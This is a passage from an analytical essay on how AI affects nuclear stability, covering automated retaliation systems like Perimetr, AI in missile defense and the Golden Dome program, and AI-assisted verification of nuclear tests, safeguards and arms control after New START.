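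Dispersing missile launchers as a precaution can be especially dangerous in a crisis. Fetter and Sankaran warn that if satellites show launchers preparing to leave their bases, a rival may see a last chance to destroy them. During fighting at sea, American forces hunting China's attack submarines might accidentally come close to its missile submarines, and China could conclude that the United States was trying to disarm it.

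### Perimetr and automated threats

A state that fears losing its leaders could also automate part of its retaliation, as the Soviet Union did with Perimetr, also called Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the system monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, automatically passed launch authority to its operator, a lower-ranking official. Winter-Levy describes it as triggering retaliation automatically, but Schwartz and Horowitz's version fits better with other accounts, in which a human remained involved. Russia reportedly still has the system.

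Perimetr could reduce the risk of a mistaken launch. A leader who trusts it can wait when a warning looks doubtful, because retaliation will follow even if the leader dies. But if its sensors falsely indicated a nuclear attack while communications were down, a human official would be the last safeguard, and replacing that person with AI would remove it. North Korea may be considering a similar arrangement, since it declared in 2022 that a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

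Schwartz and Horowitz are more concerned that a state could use automation to support aggression. They ran survey experiments with members of the British Parliament and the public, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries, including Britain, if they come to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and they were more willing to back down. Such a threat is ordinarily hard to believe because carrying it out would invite retaliation. Automation makes it more believable by appearing to take away Russia's choice.

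The experiments show that automation could affect how politicians judge a threat, but real leaders would have access to intelligence and advisers. Russia would have to convince them that it had such a system and couldn't turn it off, which would be hard to prove. If Russia convinced them, NATO might stay out of the war, which would avoid one path to nuclear escalation. But Russia would also have more reason to invade, and a fault in the system or a misunderstanding about what would trigger it could start a nuclear war that neither side wanted.

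### When AI reassures a nuclear state

The same technologies can make a state more confident in its second strike. Stefanick expects new undersea sensors to protect missile submarines more than they threaten them, because a navy can install and maintain sensors near its own coast much more easily than across a distant ocean. AI could analyze their data and warn a submarine's crew that a hunter was approaching. A government that trusted this protection would have less reason to launch on warning or give up control over its weapons.

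Large groups of small satellites could keep a state in contact with its forces after an attack, since an opponent would have to destroy many of them to cut the connection. AI could help reroute messages around damaged satellites, but most of the benefit comes from the number of satellites and would exist without AI.

Surveillance can also reassure the state that uses it. If satellites show that a rival's launchers are still in their garrisons, a report that the rival is about to attack becomes less believable. But the rival may worry that the same images would help someone attack the launchers, so it might move them, which would remove the reassurance.

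A state can test how well its own forces are hidden without its rival's cooperation. It could buy commercial satellite images of the areas where its launchers are hidden and see whether its own AI can find them. If the AI fails, that is some evidence the hiding works, though a rival may have better sensors. If the AI finds them, the state can try a new net or decoy and test again, which is cheaper and safer than putting its missiles on higher alert.

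## AI in missile defense

A state that can't find all of an opponent's hidden missiles may hope to shoot down the ones that survive its attack. It could use the same interceptors to stop a missile launched by accident. Missile defense can therefore weaken deterrence or save a city, and AI could strengthen both effects.

The United States has one system to protect all 50 states from a limited attack with long-range missiles. It has 44 interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. Each releases a kill vehicle, which steers itself into the path of the warhead and destroys it by collision. The Trump administration wants to add many more layers of defense through a program called Golden Dome.

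### From launch to collision

An interception begins with satellites separating real launches from false alarms. Once a missile's engines stop, radars and other sensors must track cold objects through space for around 20 minutes. Software combines data from seven types of sensors spread over 15 time zones, and the system keeps updating the kill vehicle in flight with new targeting data.

AI can help work out which detections belong to the same object, but only if a sensor has the object in view. GAO reports that the Pentagon is building at least 300 to 500 satellites for low orbit, partly because current satellites have trouble tracking hypersonic weapons, which maneuver as they fly. The new satellites are expected to cost nearly $35 billion through 2029, and each lasts only about five years. They may arrive late because the agency in charge overestimated how ready some of the technology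 was.

The hardest step is telling the warhead from decoys. Above the atmosphere, a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path because there is no air to slow the balloon, so the defense has to look for small differences in how the objects tumble, give off heat or reflect radar. A classifier might find patterns that engineers' rules miss, and this could be AI's most valuable contribution. Peck reports that the Pentagon, in its request for AI software, said existing tools have trouble distinguishing closely spaced objects.

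Better sensors would help too. The Space Force accepted a new radar for this task in December 2025. Collins (2026), who directs the Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that two prototype satellites for tracking missiles and everything they release will launch in 2029. But the attacker chooses the decoys, and the defender may have no measurements of them to train a classifier on. Air slows the lighter decoys when they re-enter the atmosphere, but too late for interceptors that have to hit the warhead in space.

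Commanders then assign interceptors to targets. With 20 interceptors and 10 warheads, there are 10²⁰ possible assignments, far too many for people to compare. Collins says his agency is using AI to allocate weapons, and that this matters most against large raids that come in several waves. Conventional optimization software can also do much of this work. With either method, people have to decide in advance whether a city deserves more protection than a missile base.

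Finally, sensors have to show whether the collision destroyed the warhead or just a decoy. AI could help interpret the sensor data on the debris, and a quick answer would let commanders avoid firing unnecessary interceptors.

### Shooting from orbit

Hitting a missile while its engines are still burning avoids most of the decoy problem, because the missile hasn't released its decoys yet. But the engines burn for only three to five minutes, so the interceptors have to be close. Golden Dome would put some interceptors in orbit.

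The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates the cost of a defense matching President Trump's order. According to details quoted in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the system would need 7,800 interceptors in orbit to engage just 10 missiles at once, with two shots at each. Because satellites in low orbit keep moving, there would be 390 interceptors in orbit for every one in the right place at the right time. Air resistance would bring each one down after about five years. Over 20 years, the orbiting interceptors would cost $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each missile they could engage at once.

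AI can give space-based interceptors more time to reach a missile, though it can't change their orbits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile burns for 180 seconds, satellites take 45 seconds to detect and track it, and officers take 30 seconds to approve a shot. That leaves an interceptor 105 seconds to reach the missile before it burns out. If software cut the approval to 5 seconds, the interceptor would have 130 seconds and could cover an area about 50% larger, so roughly a third fewer interceptors could do the same job. This creates a strong financial incentive to remove people from the decision.

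### The interceptor arithmetic

If each interceptor has a chance *p* of destroying a warhead and failures are independent, *n* interceptors destroy it with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale unofficially puts *p*, the chance of a successful intercept, at 55 percent for today's interceptors. A 2021 Missile Defense Agency fact sheet lists 92 successes in 112 attempts, or 82 percent, but that total includes three shorter-range systems. The chance in a real attack could be well below either number, since crews prepare for tests and a real attacker would try to surprise them.

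If each interceptor has a 55 percent chance (*p*) of stopping a warhead, firing four at each warhead stops it about 96 percent of the time, and 44 interceptors can cover 11 warheads. If AI raised *p* to 80 percent, two interceptors per warhead would give the same protection, and the 44 could cover 22 warheads. The table compares the two cases. The 80 percent figure is hypothetical.

| Attack | Interceptors per warhead | Chance of stopping every warhead, at 55% / 80% | Average number getting through, at 55% / 80% |
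|---|---|---|---|
| 1 warhead | 4 | 96% / 99.8% | 0.04 / 0.002 |
| 11 warheads | 4 | 63% / 98% | 0.5 / 0.02 |
| 22 warheads | 2 | 0.7% / 41% | 4.5 / 0.9 |
| 400 warheads | 1 each for 44 of them | 0% / 0% | 376 / 365 |

AI adds little to missile defense against a single accidental launch, because the defender could fire eight of today's interceptors and have a 99.8 percent chance of stopping the warhead. It adds a lot against an attack with 11 or 22 warheads. In an attack with 400 warheads, 356 would get through even if all 44 interceptors worked perfectly.

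Firing one interceptor at a time and checking the result before firing another could save as many interceptors as improving them. If each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of success and the defender fires up to four at each warhead, it would use about 1.7 per warhead on average, so 44 interceptors would cover about 25 warheads. But the defender has to wait for each interceptor to arrive before checking the result, and four attempts in a row may not fit into a 30-minute flight. The alternative is to fire several together. *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says* (Wasserbly) describes a test in which the military launched two interceptors at one target, and the first destroyed it.

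Small defenses worry large nuclear powers because they could stop the few warheads that survive a first strike. In the earlier example of 50 hidden launchers, an attack left five survivors on average and had only a 0.5 percent chance of leaving none. If each survivor carried one warhead, 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of destroying its target, would raise the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation to about 97 percent. If five survivors carried three warheads each, the same interceptors would have about a 21 percent chance of stopping all 15. Raising each interceptor's success rate to 80 percent would increase that chance to 86 percent.

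### When every interceptor makes the same mistake

These figures hold only if interceptors fail independently. Kill vehicles that use the same sensor and software will tend to home in on the same wrong object. If there is a 10 percent chance that a decoy diverts all of them, four interceptors stop the warhead about 86 percent of the time instead of 96, and firing all 44 could not raise the chance above 90. If every failure had a shared cause, four interceptors would do no better than one, and the chance of stopping the warhead would be 55 percent.

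Decoys can use up interceptors just by leaving defenders unsure which object is the warhead. If a missile releases one warhead and nine equally plausible decoys, firing four interceptors at each object uses 40 of the 44 interceptors. AI that correctly ruled out eight of the decoys would cut this to eight. But if the AI had a 5 percent chance of ruling out the warhead by mistake, firing more interceptors at the remaining objects could not raise the chance of stopping the warhead above 95 percent.

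Berkowitz (2026), the Pentagon's assistant secretary for space policy, argues that having several layers of defense reduces how well each layer must perform. If two layers each stop 80 percent of warheads, together they stop 96 percent. Layering works if the layers fail for different reasons, as an orbital interceptor aimed at a missile whose engines are still burning and a ground-based one aimed at a warhead might. It works much less well if every layer relies on the same AI model to identify the warhead. Separate models trained on data from different sensors would be safer, and commanders could fire at least one interceptor at the object rated second most likely to be the warhead.

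### Golden Dome in late 2026

President Trump ordered the Golden Dome program in January 2025, asking for a defense against missile attacks by "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries." Its first stage has a much narrower aim. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, said in September that it is prioritizing defense against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack." A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders. The military plans to integrate existing systems for this first stage by 2028 and add newer technology, such as directed-energy weapons, by 2035.

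Some parts of missile defense are moving quickly. Twelve contractors working on orbital interceptors have passed ground tests, and flight tests should start in 2027. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the command-and-control system has passed several tests, though the Pentagon has released few details. Interceptors for the existing ground-based system are harder to speed up. After problems with a rocket motor, the first flight test of the replacement interceptor is planned for 2029.

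Guetlein (2026) told the Senate the program would cost about $185 billion through 2035, while CBO estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The two figures cover different periods and probably different systems. CBO priced the full order because the Pentagon had not said what it would build, and noted that some of the money might come from other budgets. The Pentagon also refused CBO's requests for briefings. In November, Senate appropriators called for an independent estimate and criticized the Pentagon for relying on one-time funding. Guetlein had warned in August that the budget dispute put the program at risk, but his deputy said in November that money already under contract was keeping it on track.

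Guetlein wants AI and automation to speed up decisions. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) quotes a September speech in which he said that command and control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with "more and more automation" as the threat accelerates. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that other senior military leaders also see a key role for AI. Some supporters would go further. One, writing in Defense One (2025), describes AI that recommends shots and cuts the number of people needed for fire control from a dozen to two. Lisa Porter, a former Pentagon research official, thinks the system must make decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

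Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome but think its designers have neglected the rules for using it. They say nobody has specified who decides that the threat has accelerated, which shots the machine may then take, or what happens if an opponent learns how to trigger that decision. They find contracts for sensors and interceptors but none for the rules that connect the two. They also point to a 2024 attack in Jordan, where nobody fired an interceptor at a drone that arrived at the same time as a returning friendly drone and killed three American soldiers.

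Mistaking a harmless launch for an attack could be worse for nuclear stability than missing a real attack. An orbital interceptor would have to strike within minutes of liftoff. If an automated system observed 200 harmless launches a year and mistook one in a thousand for an attack, it would shoot at a harmless rocket about once every five years. If the rocket were Russian or Chinese and the system had switched to automatic because of a crisis, the rocket's owner could easily take the shot for the start of a war.

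### Which side a defense protects

Berkowitz argues that Golden Dome will strengthen deterrence by protecting American retaliatory forces and reducing a rival's incentive to strike first. The argument is plausible for some kinds of defense. A defense of cities has to be nearly perfect, but a defense of missile silos can succeed by saving a tenth of them, because even a few dozen surviving missiles could do terrible damage. Protecting leaders from a surprise strike also removes one reason to let lower-ranking officers, or a machine like Perimetr, order retaliation.

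Missile defense can also make small attacks less useful to an opponent. A state with three missiles might threaten to use one to keep the United States out of a war, but the threat is less useful if the missile probably won't arrive. A leader who receives a warning of five missiles, like the one the Soviet system gave in 1983, can risk waiting if the defense would probably stop all five. This benefit holds whether or not the warning is true, as long as the leader doesn't overestimate the defense.

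The main objection is that a small defense works much better for a state that strikes first than for one that waits. Suppose China had 600 warheads that could reach the United States, and 44 American interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of success, could stop about 35 of them. If China struck first with all 600, 565 would still get through, so the defense would hardly matter. But if the United States struck first and destroyed 90 percent of the warheads, the defense would cut China's retaliation from 60 warheads to 25. In the terms used earlier, the defense greatly reduces *R*, the damage from retaliation, and barely changes *L*, the damage from being struck first, which lowers the threshold for attacking. Twenty-five nuclear explosions would still be a catastrophe that no sane president would accept lightly, but China's planners have to consider what an American president might believe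 in a crisis.

Pimpale makes a stronger version of this argument, claiming that some weapons will always survive a first strike, so a disarming strike would need missile defense to be viable. Pimpale calls current defenses "grossly inadequate" for this, and the scenario depends on AI making very large interceptor fleets affordable in the 2030s.

### How Russia and China have responded

In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China called Golden Dome deeply destabilizing. They objected to putting interceptors in orbit and to combining missile defenses with the ability to destroy missiles before launch, the combination in the example above.

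Russia and China were building weapons that can get around missile defenses long before Golden Dome. In 2001, the United States announced that it would leave the 1972 treaty that limited missile defenses. In a 2018 speech, Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons as an answer to that decision and to the defenses that followed. The weapons included Avangard, a hypersonic glide vehicle carried by a long-range missile, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Guetlein told the Senate that Russia has since fielded Avangard and tested Burevestnik. He also said that China is building hundreds of new long-range missiles and has tested a weapon that travels partway around the Earth in orbit, which makes it harder to detect and intercept.

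Guetlein presents these weapons as reasons for building Golden Dome, while Putin presented Russia's as a response to American defenses. Both accounts can be true, because each side in an arms race responds to what the other builds. It is hard to say how many of China's new missiles are a response to American defenses rather than to better surveillance or something else. The full response to Golden Dome will probably take years to appear.

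CBO expects that North Korea or another regional opponent might build more missiles or better decoys. Russia and China could already overwhelm the system CBO priced, but they might expand their forces anyway to be sure. An opponent could build many missiles for what it would cost to let the system's orbital layer engage one more.

### When better defense lowers the risk

AI in missile defense is most likely to reduce the risk of nuclear war when the defense could stop an accidental launch or a few missiles from a smaller state, but is clearly too small to stop the missiles Russia or China would have left after an attack. Russia's arsenal is large enough to leave a wide margin, while China's leaves less. Better American tracking of hidden launchers would shrink China's margin further, so missile defense and tracking are more dangerous together than either is alone.

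The benefit is less certain in the case of North Korea, whose arsenal is small enough that existing interceptors could stop much of its retaliation. That may discourage a deliberate attack, but it may also lead North Korea to build more missiles, fire them all at once, or automate its response.

A defense is also safer if rivals can easily see its limits. Satellites can count interceptor silos, but a software update that let those interceptors handle twice as many warheads would be as hard to detect as better tracking software. A cautious rival might therefore assume it had happened. Golden Dome's stated purpose adds to this uncertainty. Its first stage is narrow, but SpaceWar reports that the 2026 National Defense Strategy also calls for options to defeat "large missile barrages."

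Automation is less dangerous when an interceptor can hit only objects already falling toward the defended country. Few peaceful objects do that, so a mistake would usually just waste an interceptor. Orbital interceptors can hit rockets, including peaceful ones, just after they leave another country's territory. To reduce that risk, the United States could require a person to confirm that an attack is under way before the system can fire automatically, and could load other countries' launch notices into the system beforehand. Human confirmation would use up some of the seconds that AI saves, so the same coverage would require more interceptors in orbit.

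## Checking arms control agreements and nuclear safeguards with AI

A country that can't see how far a rival's missile force or missile defense has grown may assume the worst and build more weapons. Arms control agreements reduce this uncertainty by setting limits that each side can check. States do much of the checking with their own satellites and sensors, known as national technical means. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs safeguards, which are inspections and monitoring meant to detect anyone diverting nuclear material to weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) monitors the world for nuclear tests.

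No verification system catches every violation. The United States has called a treaty effectively verifiable if it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond, according to NTI's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. One hidden missile would hardly matter between two states that each deploy more than a thousand warheads. Safeguards have to catch much smaller violations, because even a single bomb would matter a great deal in a state that has promised to have none.

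### Counting launchers from orbit

Missile silos are the easiest launchers to count. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) estimates that digging one American Minuteman silo removes about 1,100 cubic meters of earth, which leaves a visible pile. Over two months in 2021, several teams of outside analysts reported hundreds of new silos in northern China. Mobile launchers, submarines and bombers are built in a few well-known factories, so analysts can watch what comes out of them.

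AI can do the repetitive work of comparing radar images from successive satellite passes, picking out objects that have moved and sorting them by type. Morić and Korda show an algorithm detecting and classifying airplanes and helicopters at Dyagilevo, a Russian air base. Their example shows that the method can work, but they give no error rate. Some distinctions are too fine for commercial satellites. Nuclear-capable American B-52 bombers have a fin that other B-52s lack, but it is about 30 centimeters long and would be one pixel long in a high-resolution commercial image.

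Counting launchers for a treaty is much easier than tracking them in a war, because the other side declares how many it has and where it keeps them, and analysts have months to compare the declaration with images.

### Telling a nuclear test from an earthquake

The CTBTO's sensors detect waves in the ground, the ocean and the air, and sample the air for radioactive material. They send 36 gigabytes of data a day to Vienna, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years*. Software groups signals from several stations into possible events, and analysts decide which events are real and then work out what caused them. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, while in an earthquake rock slips along a fault, so the two produce different mixtures of waves. A chemical explosion can look much like a nuclear one, and radioactive traces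 are the best proof of which it was.

The best measurements of AI's performance are of how well it tells real events from false ones. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) uses 587,407 events that the CTBTO's software generated over ten years. Experts had rejected 58 percent of them. The paper's new models also considered the stations that recorded nothing, because a real event of a given size should have reached some of them. The best model discarded 72 percent of the false events while keeping 95 percent of the real ones.

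That would save analysts a lot of work, but 5 percent of real events is a large loss. The test year contained 61,658 events. If the share of real ones was the same as in the full data set, the model would have removed about 26,000 false events and 1,300 real ones. Nearly all of the real ones would be earthquakes, but a state could hide a weapons test if the model removed that one event. It would be safer to use the model to decide which events analysts review first.

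Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, report that the CTBTO uses machine learning to separate explosions from earthquakes, combining several kinds of sensor data. AI's role there is still developing, and a panel at the organization's 2025 conference, CTBTO's *Learning, Deep Learning, and High-Performance Computing* (2025), discussed how such tools could support its work. Kharita and Denolle (2025), in *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination*, trained models on more than 70,000 events in the American Pacific Northwest to separate earthquakes, explosions, surface events and noise. Neural networks trained on images of how each signal's frequencies change over time did best. But none of the explosions was a nuclear test, and a regional network records small events much better than a sparse global one.

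A dispute in 2026 showed that very small nuclear tests remain difficult to verify. The United States accused China of a secret nuclear test near Lop Nur on June 22, 2020, and put its magnitude at about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. China denied the accusation. The CTBTO (2026) confirmed two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart but could not determine their cause. It said they were far below the size at which its network can identify a nuclear test, about 500 tonnes of TNT. In an NPR report carried by Connecticut Public (2026), an outside seismologist said that only one station had recorded the signal and that it could have been natural. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found that satellite images did not settle the question either.

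More sensitive software may not settle such disputes. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) searched three days of data from the region for signals that resembled earlier events and found 30 candidates, while the official bulletin listed one. Their timing suggests that most came from mining and other industry, and analysts would still have to review them all. A lower detection threshold makes a test harder to hide, but it also picks up more small events that a suspicious government could call tests.

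Inspectors on the ground might find evidence that seismic data can't provide. The test-ban treaty allows such inspections only after it enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications.

### Reviewing safeguards footage and accounts

The IAEA can't keep an inspector at every nuclear plant, so it relies on equipment between visits. It says it has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Inspectors review the footage to confirm that nobody moved nuclear material without declaring it. AI can learn to recognize relevant activity, such as a crane lifting a container of used fuel, and skip hours of footage in which people only walk past.

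Europe has the clearest published result. Euratom, which runs the European Union's safeguards, is introducing a tool that its inspectors helped train. The tool cut the events needing close manual review from 700 in a six-month period to 11, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). The Centre, which developed the tool, says it still spots everything that matters but gives no figure for missed events. The IAEA has studied a similar approach with two American laboratories in *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity*, and says AI is already helping with its video reviews.

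Inspectors can't use ordinary footage to test whether such a tool would catch a real diversion, because almost none of it contains one. Suppose they check 50 of the 689 events that the European tool discarded and find nothing relevant. That result would not be very surprising even if about 40 of the discarded events, or 6 percent, were relevant. Inspectors could learn more by staging suspicious movements and seeing whether the software flags them. A presentation from an IAEA technical meeting recommends adding simulations to the training data and penalizing missed events. It also predicts that AI will assist inspectors but not replace them.

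To check nuclear material accounts, inspectors take the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with the measured closing stock. The two never match exactly, because every measurement has some error and some material stays in the pipes. A large gap, or a series of small ones in the same direction, could mean that someone is removing material. AI could search for such patterns across many accounts and sensor readings at once.

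No measured results for AI on this task appear to be public, and false alarms would be a problem. If 100 honest plants closed their accounts every month and the software flagged 5 percent of those accounts, there would be 60 false alarms a year. An inspector can resolve an alarm by weighing and sampling the material, but the software has only the recorded numbers, which a cheating operator may have falsified.

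### Searching for secret sites and illicit trade

Cameras and accounts cover only the places a state has declared, which is why inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret nuclear program until 1991. AI can search satellite images for places that resemble known nuclear facilities, using features such as fences, construction or unusual heat. Allison and Herzog say that combining AI with heat-sensing satellites shows early promise, but that deliberate concealment still makes automatic detection difficult. They also report that national intelligence agencies use pattern-recognition software on trade, financial and shipping records to find illicit purchases.

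Secret nuclear facilities are so rare that, as in the search for mobile launchers, most of the sites flagged by even an excellent classifier would be innocent. In an example with invented numbers, a country has 100,000 industrial sites, and 10 of them are secret nuclear facilities. The software detects 95 percent of the secret facilities and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other sites. A second check of the flagged sites, using different evidence such as trade records, then confirms 90 percent of the real facilities and wrongly confirms 2 percent of the false leads.

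| Stage | Secret facilities flagged | Ordinary sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 10 of 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| After image screening | 9.5 on average | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | 8.6 on average | About 20 | 30% |

The first screen removes 99 percent of the work, but more than 99 percent of the sites it flags are false leads. A government that treated every flagged site as proof would make about a thousand false accusations. The second check cuts the list to about 29 sites, which analysts could study closely. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because a chemical plant that looks like a nuclear facility may also buy similar equipment.

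If concealment cut the detection rate to 50 percent, the screen would miss five of the ten facilities and still produce about 1,000 false leads. AI may also help states hide a weapons program, so a detection rate measured today may later fall.

Inspectors eventually have to check a lead in person. The IAEA gained broader inspection rights after it failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, but only in states that accept them. Elsewhere, the agency may have a good lead and still be able to do no more than ask the government, which can refuse to answer.

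### What ended with New START

The end of New START in February 2026 removed the most detailed system for checking large nuclear arsenals, although most of it had already stopped working. Inspections had stopped before Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the United States responded to the suspension by withholding its own data. The treaty had required each side to put a unique identifier on every missile, launcher and bomber. It was the first to verify actual warhead numbers, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

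| New START measure | What it provided | What satellites and AI could provide instead |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 18 inspections a year | Identifier checks and warhead counts on selected missiles | Launcher counts; warhead counts only if the host displays them |
| Data exchanges twice a year | Numbers, types and locations of weapons | An estimate, with no declaration to compare it with |
| Notifications | Moves, new launchers and changes in status | Some of these changes, if a satellite passes at the right time |
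| Data from up to five missile tests a year | Information on missile performance | Very little |

Satellites can still detect large violations. In January 2025, nearly two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the US State Department reported with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. But American analysts had a baseline from years of inspections to help them interpret what they saw, and that baseline is becoming more outdated each year.

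The fastest way for either country to expand its arsenal is to add warheads to missiles it already has, which is hard to detect from orbit. Morić and Korda warn that both countries could add hundreds of warheads this way, perhaps doubling their deployed arsenals within a few years, without building new silos or submarines. Inspectors could catch this by choosing a missile and counting its warheads, but satellite images normally show only a closed silo door.

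### Verification without inspectors

Morić and Korda propose that governments replace inspections with "cooperative technical means," in which the inspected country helps the other's satellites monitor it. The inspecting country would choose a silo and a time, and the inspected country would open the silo door as a satellite passed. To allow a warhead count, it would remove the missile's nose cover and show the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. At storage sites, it could lay metal chains across the roads. A passing truck would shift the chains, and AI would detect the change by comparing radar images from before and after.

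Some of this looks feasible now. Loading a large Russian missile into its silo takes about 12 hours and needs cranes and other heavy vehicles, so satellites that pass overhead more often than that should usually catch it. Seeing whether an open launch tube contains a missile is harder. In one commercial image, Morić and Korda can't tell whether the bumps inside a submarine's tubes are missile canisters or protective seals. Military satellites have much sharper cameras. An American image that Donald Trump posted in 2019 showed details as small as about 10 centimeters.

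Remote checks disrupt a base less than visits do and could be much more frequent. Suppose a state secretly adds warheads to 10 percent of its missiles. Ten perfect on-site inspections, each of one randomly chosen missile, would have a combined 65 percent chance of catching it. Fifty remote checks of randomly chosen missiles would have a 92 percent chance, even if each check of a missile with extra warheads noticed them only half the time. But more checks won't help if the host can fool the satellite every time, such as by removing the extra warheads before each display. Morić and Korda would guard against this by giving the host too little notice to remove them.

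A camera can't tell a real warhead from a dummy. Under New START, inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that an object was not nuclear. Remote imaging gives only an upper limit on the number of warheads a missile carries, and it can't show what is inside a storage bunker. These limits matter most for Russia's 1,000 to 2,000 shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not cover.

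The two sides could avoid counting warheads by agreeing to assign a fixed number to each missile. If 300 missiles could carry four warheads each but were counted as carrying one, up to 900 warheads would go uncounted. Counting every missile at its full capacity would prevent this, but both countries would then probably exceed the old limit of 1,550 without adding any weapons, so they would need a higher limit or fewer missiles.

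The proposal is convincing for launchers but much weaker for warheads. It would still be better than no agreement, because it would restore declarations that each side could test.

### Whether rivals would trust the software

A country accused of violating an agreement may not accept an AI model's output as evidence, even if the accuser finds it convincing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that traditional verification relies on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. Under an earlier treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. No comparably accepted method exists for examining the inside of a neural network. The paper is about controls on military AI, but a government accused on the basis of an opaque model's output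 could object for the same reason.

The simplest answer is to use AI only to find evidence that people can judge without it. If software detects an undeclared launcher, the accusing country can show the photograph. Commercial satellite images are useful because a government can publish them without revealing what its spy satellites can do. Each side could also run its own software on the same images and discuss only the results that differ.

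Explainability matters more for seismic data, which people often can't judge at a glance. Cohen and colleagues built a model that shows how much each kind of evidence contributed to its classification. It rejected 59 percent of false events, compared with 72 percent for their best but less transparent model. The lower rate seems acceptable if it lets a skeptical government check the reasoning. They also kept an event's location out of the final decision, because a cheater could test in places that the model treated as less suspicious.

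A state that can study a model's software may find ways to fool it, but keeping the model secret gives the other side a reason to reject its results. A compromise would be to share the test results and the underlying images while withholding some details of the model.

Training data are another weak point. Very few secret nuclear facilities have been discovered, and a model may learn features peculiar to those few. It could miss a new design while flagging every building that resembles an old one. Images of ordinary factories are plentiful, so the false-positive rate is much easier to measure than the detection rate. Governments should therefore be skeptical when a developer claims that a model detects 95 percent of secret facilities, since there are only a handful of known cases to test it on.

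An operator might also alter the data before it reaches an AI. The IAEA puts its cameras in housings that reveal tampering and protects the footage with three layers of cryptography. These measures can show that the images came unaltered from the camera, but not that the scene in front of it was genuine. Inspectors therefore still need to visit.

Even a good tool may take years to enter service. Allison and Herzog attribute the delay to sovereignty concerns, commercial secrecy, lengthy validation and bureaucratic inertia. Some of that delay is justified, because an agency that wrongly accused a state based on an untested model would find it harder to convince others of later violations.

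### Showing launchers without exposing them

An image good enough to verify a launcher may also help an enemy destroy it. A series of images reveals when launchers leave their base and which roads they use. A cooperative display would also give the other side the clear, correctly labeled pictures it needs to train software that recognizes launchers in war. The state being inspected might then become less confident in its ability to launch a second strike, even though the agreement was meant to reassure it.

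This conflict hardly affects silos, because rivals already know where they are. It is manageable for submarines, because rivals can count them in port without knowing where they go afterward. It is hardest to manage for mobile launchers, especially for China, which has fewer weapons to lose than Russia.

Morić and Korda suggest a compromise for mobile launchers. The host country would put markings on them that are readable in satellite images taken at their base, and could cover or remove the markings when a launcher left on patrol. The markings could identify the base but not the individual launcher, which would still allow a count but make each vehicle harder to follow. But analysts who spot an unmarked launcher on a road in a satellite image couldn't tell whether it is a declared one on patrol or an illegal extra.

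The host could also show inspectors one base at a time. With ten bases of equal size, nine-tenths of the launchers would stay hidden during any count. To stop the host from moving surplus launchers away from the base under inspection, the two sides could freeze traffic between bases for a few hours. AI could compare radar images of the roads to check that nothing had moved. A freeze makes launchers easier to target, so it should be short and never take place in a crisis.

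Another option is for a joint center to receive the images and release only the totals, several days later. The delay hardly reduces the value of a count, but it makes the location of a moving launcher useless for an attack. These designs can limit only what an agreement adds to a rival's knowledge, because each side could still photograph the same display with its own satellites.

### When better detection helps an agreement

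Better detection can make an agreement possible when both governments want a limit and fear only that the other will cheat. In 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty limiting missile launchers and bombers. The US Senate never ratified it, but both countries observed it until 1986. They monitored each other with satellites and other intelligence, without on-site inspections. AI could make a similar arrangement easier to monitor today.

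But governments also make a political judgment about how much verification is enough. New START's negotiators settled on 18 inspections a year, and Morić and Korda point out that this number was not special. A government that distrusts its rival can always demand more verification, and one that dislikes an arms limit can use imperfect verification as an excuse to oppose it.

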